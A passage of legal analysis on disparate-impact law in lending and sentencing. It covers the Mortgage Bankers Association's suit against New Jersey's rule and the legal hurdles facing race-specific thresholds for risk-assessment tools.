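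Seven federal agencies have also rescinded a 2022 statement that encouraged lenders to offer these programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The Federal Reserve withdrew it separately. The lawsuit the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed in October challenges both the new limits and the removal of disparate impact.

Even if that suit succeeds, the exception protects lenders only from claims under ECOA, and an applicant could still sue under section 1981. Programmes for particular areas or income levels are safer for lenders. The CFPB confirmed that these need no exception if they are open to applicants of every race and sex and their criteria are not proxies or pretexts. A bank that chose an area because most of its residents were Black might not meet the last condition.

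### The mortgage bankers' suit against New Jersey

On 3 September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group with more than 2,000 members, sued in federal court to block New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) quotes the association's lawyers calling the rule part of "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". The association claims that the rule violates equal protection and that federal law overrides it.

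Both claims depend on the conflict between the two theories of discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association says that New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule lets claimants rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and does not require them to show that a gap is large or statistically significant (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In housing and home lending, the business must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The association argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make decisions by race, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2026), which represents the association, calls this a "double-bind".

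The argument has some force. Proving that no better model exists is difficult, and a lender that fears it will fail may instead adjust its approvals until the gap disappears. A federal appeals court has also found similar pressure unconstitutional. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), it struck down rules that pushed radio stations to hire by race, even though the rules set no quotas.

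But the Pacific Legal Foundation overstates its case when it says businesses have only one reliable way to avoid liability. New Jersey lets a lender justify its model, and a lender can search for a better one, as the rent-record example shows. The foundation also says *Inclusive Communities* requires remedies to be race-neutral, but Justice Kennedy wrote that courts should strive to make them race-neutral.

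The claim that federal law overrides the rule looks weaker. ECOA displaces state credit laws only where they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not find a state law inconsistent merely because it protects applicants more. The association therefore has to show that lenders cannot comply with New Jersey's rule without breaking federal law. A lender that tests its model, changes an input and applies the new model to everyone would probably comply with both.

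### Race-specific thresholds in sentencing

A state that set race-specific thresholds for a sentencing tool would face a harder legal test than any private lender. The thresholds would explicitly classify people by race, so courts would apply strict scrutiny even if the state meant to help a disadvantaged group. Sex-specific scales do not face strict scrutiny. The state also could not defend the thresholds as a way to avoid a federal disparate-impact claim, because criminal defendants generally have no such claim.

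Separate thresholds are easiest to justify when arrest data are biased. In an earlier example, police arrested half of the reoffenders in one group and three-quarters in the other. A person whose real risk of reoffending is 60% would have a 30% risk of arrest in the first group and a 45% risk in the second. If a state wanted judges to act at a real risk of 60%, a tool that predicts arrests would need a threshold of 30% for the first group and 45% for the second, so that people with the same real risk are treated alike.

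This resembles the remedy for specific, identified discrimination that *Students for Fair Admissions* still allows. The state would need strong evidence that policing was discriminatory and by how much, and would have to show that no race-neutral correction would work. Since no one observes how much crime goes unpunished in each group, the state could rarely prove that 30% and 45% were the right figures. Thresholds chosen only to equalise false positive rates would be even harder to defend, because those rates can differ without any discrimination.

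The correction would also be legally easier to challenge than the original disparity. A white defendant sentenced under the lower threshold could cite the rule itself, and the state would have to justify it, whereas a Black defendant challenging the uncorrected tool would have to prove that someone intended the harm, which McCleskey could not do.

A state has more freedom before it adopts a tool. It can compare how several race-blind tools affect each racial group, predict arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, or give every defendant the lowest risk that any of several good models assigns, as Singh and Castillo propose for Catalonia. Under each of these policies, two defendants with identical records would get the same score. A challenger would have to prove that the state chose the tool because of its harm to a racial group, which is much harder than showing that the state used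 different thresholds for different races.
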